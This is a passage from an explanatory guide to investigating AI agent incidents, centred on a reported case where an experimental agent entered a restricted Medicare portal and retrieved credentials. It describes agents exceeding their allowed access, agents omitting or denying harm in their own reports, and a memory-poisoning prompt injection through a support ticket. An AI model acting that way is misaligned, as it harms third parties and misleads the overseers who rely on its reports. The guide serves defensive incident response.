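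OpenAI's first notice also differed from its later statement about credentials. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email could have left those credentials in use.

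The reported scope of the incident also changed. Marles had described the agents' contact with three other government sites as apparently normal. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. Agents had also tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national health institute.

### Rebuilding the Medicare case

Wang and colleagues recreated the case offline, with a browser that held a saved sign-in for the portal. The five models they tested used that sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and none entered in 30 control runs. Every model entered in at least two of its three runs, so the behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's experimental model.

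The real agent did something harder than the agents in the replication. OpenAI wrote that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The replication tests whether agents use access that is already available, so it doesn't show that these five models would find and exploit a flaw in a website. But saved sign-ins are common. An agent working in an employee's browser may be able to open her payroll account, her email and the company's bank account, so it should have a separate browser profile with none of her passwords.

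### Noticing an incident

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed past activity across "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Medicare access. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the access and alerted staff for urgent review.

The blocks that Albanese described suggest a simpler alarm. An agent that keeps trying after several refusals deserves a person's attention, especially if a later attempt succeeds. For the support agent, ordinary code could pause any run after three refused tool calls. It could also alert staff when the hourly number of refunds rises well above normal, which would catch some problems that involve no refusal.

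### What to log

An alarm only helps if the team can then work out what happened. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what a report on a compromised agent should contain, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. Most of the records below come from that list. Wang and colleagues found details missing from public reports, including the model version and the standing instructions.

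| Record | What to keep | What it could explain about a wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Exact versions and settings | Whether the errors began with an update |
| Instructions | Standing instructions and tool descriptions in use at the time | Whether someone had changed the refund rules |
| Inputs | All the text the model received on each pass, with its sources | Whether a ticket contained a hidden instruction |
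| Tool calls and results | Tool version, arguments, reply and time | Whether the lookup returned the wrong customer |
| Memory | Every read and write | Which earlier ticket a false note came from |
| Credentials | The identity and token behind each call, and the person it served | Whether the agent or a thief used the payment key |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, and what that person saw | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |

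The team needs the full text from each pass because a chat history can be misleading. When the OpenClaw assistant deleted its owner's emails, it no longer had her instruction in its context. The chat could still have contained the instruction, so an investigator who read only the chat might have concluded that the agent disobeyed.

The scaffold or a gateway should write the log to storage that the agent can't alter. It can record an identifier for each access token instead of the token itself, so that someone who steals the log doesn't get working credentials.

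The company also has to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents it discovers late. In mid-September Services Australia was checking its logs for what an agent had done in June, which would have been impossible if it deleted them after 30 days. Storage is unlikely to be a problem for an agent that handles text. If the support agent runs 2,000 times a day, with four passes per run and 20 kilobytes of text per pass, six months of logs take up about 29 gigabytes. Privacy is the harder problem, because the logs contain customers' messages and order details. The company should restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

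### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's own account of what it did is often wrong, even though asking for it is the quickest way to investigate. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 18 of 49 harmful runs (37%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in more than half of its harmful runs. A company that monitored only final messages would have missed many of these runs.

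The counts don't separate omissions from denials, and many omissions may be unintentional. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong Maria Lopez without noticing will report a successful refund.

If investigators ask an agent later why it took an action, the model composes its explanation from whatever text it still has, and can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original decision. Wang and colleagues therefore didn't count agents' explanations as evidence of cause.

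Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping the reasoning text a model produces before it acts, partly because it can help identify attacks on the model's reasoning. This text is written before the harm occurs, but investigators still need to check it against the payment ledger and the database.

### The order of response

Suppose an attacker opens a ticket claiming that the company has recalled its spring kettles and that customers no longer need to send a photo of the damage. The agent saves this as a note. Three weeks later an employee notices 60 kettle refunds in one morning, when the usual number is five.

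1. Stop the agent through the software that runs it, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop. Cancel queued actions too, including refunds still in the four-hour delay. If possible, pause the machine instead of switching it off, since some of the text the model was using may exist only while it runs.
2. Revoke every credential that the agent held or could have read. A stolen token works without the agent, as the Salesloft Drift theft showed, so stopping the run doesn't end an intruder's access.
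3. Preserve the logs, saved notes, instructions and tool versions before anyone repairs or restarts anything. Ask the model provider and the courier to keep their records as well.
4. Find other affected runs by searching for what they have in common. Here that means every run that read the false note, and every other ticket from the person who planted it.
5. Restore the records, recover what refunds it can, and return the agent's notes to a version from before the attacker's ticket. Last week's backup would bring the false note back. The agent then restarts without live credentials, in the observation stage.
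6. Notify everyone affected, tell them what remains uncertain, and name someone they can call.

Notification has to come much earlier if another organisation is still exposed. The flaw in the Medicare statistics site remained open throughout the weeks OpenAI spent checking its facts. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

Services Australia also validated the report before it acted. Its staff began checking on 14 September and took the site offline the next day, once testers had confirmed the flaw. A company can shorten this step by deciding beforehand which systems staff may switch off on suspicion alone, such as a statistics site but probably not a payment system.

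The same planning should cover who needs to be told. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's security chief answered that the initial effort had gone into verification, mitigation and searching for further activity.

### What differs from an ordinary software incident

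Programmers can often check a repair to ordinary software by repeating the steps that caused the fault, but an agent may not repeat its mistake even when nobody has repaired anything. The outcome varied between runs in six of the 15 replications that Wang and colleagues ran 30 times each. One clean rerun of the kettle tickets would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is safe again. The team should start from the saved text and run the decision many times with the false note and many times without it. This requires the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then.

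The usual repairs do not remove poisoned memory. The false recall would stay in the support agent's notes even if the team restarted the agent, reinstalled its software or switched to a better model. The delay between the attack and the harm also makes the cause harder to find. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who builds up a compromise gradually may take longer than the company keeps its logs. The team should also check whether the agent passed the note to another agent, since clearing the first agent's memory would not delete the second agent's copy.

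There may be no faulty component to repair. In this case, the notes feature saved a note, the refund tool paid valid refunds and the model followed what looked like company policy. The system let a stranger's claim become a policy, and no single part was responsible for preventing that. Pustozerova and colleagues describe such vulnerabilities as a property of the whole system.

Reconstructing events can also take longer. An agent's run may involve several machines whose clocks are out of sync. A browser agent's log may record only that it clicked on part of a page, so an investigator has to work out whether the click landed on, for example, a button marked "approve".

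Incidents involving agents don't always fit the traditional assumption in security reports that a malicious outsider has attacked the organisation that runs the system. In the Medicare case, nobody attacked OpenAI's agent, and the harm was to a third party. OpenAI had the record of what the agent intended and did, while Services Australia had the server logs, so neither could complete the investigation alone.

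### What an incident report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording both what the agent could do by design and what it did during the incident.

| | By design | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Refunds up to $100 need no approval | No employee saw any of the 60 refunds before payment |
| Tools | The agent can look up orders, issue refunds, send email and track parcels | The refund tool's calls, arguments and replies |
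| Other agents | Each agent's role and permissions | The agents that took part, and the messages between them |

The comparison can show whether an incident came from a bad design or from a departure from the design. In the kettle case, the agent stayed within its permitted autonomy, so the company should reconsider the design. If someone had switched off a required approval, the same 60 refunds would need a different remedy.

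The paper also calls for details of where outside data came from, what changed in the operating system, and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task to the one that acted. It distinguishes an agent that uses an employee's permissions from one with its own identity, because the difference affects whether the incident involved a failure of access control.

The proposal concerns agents that attackers have compromised, though Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of the agent could also be used for incidents that an agent causes itself. They call the scheme preliminary, haven't settled which fields should be mandatory, and don't report testing it on real incidents.

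Wang and colleagues found that public incident reports seldom give the model and its version, the agent's instructions, the software around it, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harmful action. Of the 51 replications in which the main models at first caused no harm, 11 needed a product detail that the reports had left out. OpenAI's account of the Medicare case, as IT-Online reproduces it, is unusually specific about the task but describes the model only as experimental and internal.

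Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. A full transcript may contain personal data or show other attackers what works. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone could attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in a report. An attacker who knows the reporting format could also design an attack that leaves no trace in the report. If an agent drafts the report, an instruction hidden in the evidence could mislead the agent.

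For standardised reports, they favour broad categories over narrative text, because narratives can identify people and companies. Broad categories would make incidents easier to count but harder to replicate, because the reports would omit the conversation and tool results that replication needs. They also suggest giving different levels of detail to the public, to people who reproduce incidents and to courts, which would ease this conflict. Investigators could then receive the transcript, while the public report gives the cause, the permissions involved and the harm.

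### Where the law requires a report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty wouldn't apply to a retailer that uses one of these models in a support agent, because the retailer isn't the model's provider.

The Act's broader rules for high-risk systems don't yet clearly create duties for companies that run agents. These rules include keeping logs for at least six months, but the EU has deferred them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The related reporting duty applies only if a compromise causes harm. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

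Australian officials told the minister on 18 September that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. The government has since set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone broke the law, and Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

For most companies, the first law to check is ordinary data-protection law. If the support agent sends one customer's records to another customer, rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can apply just as if an employee had sent them.
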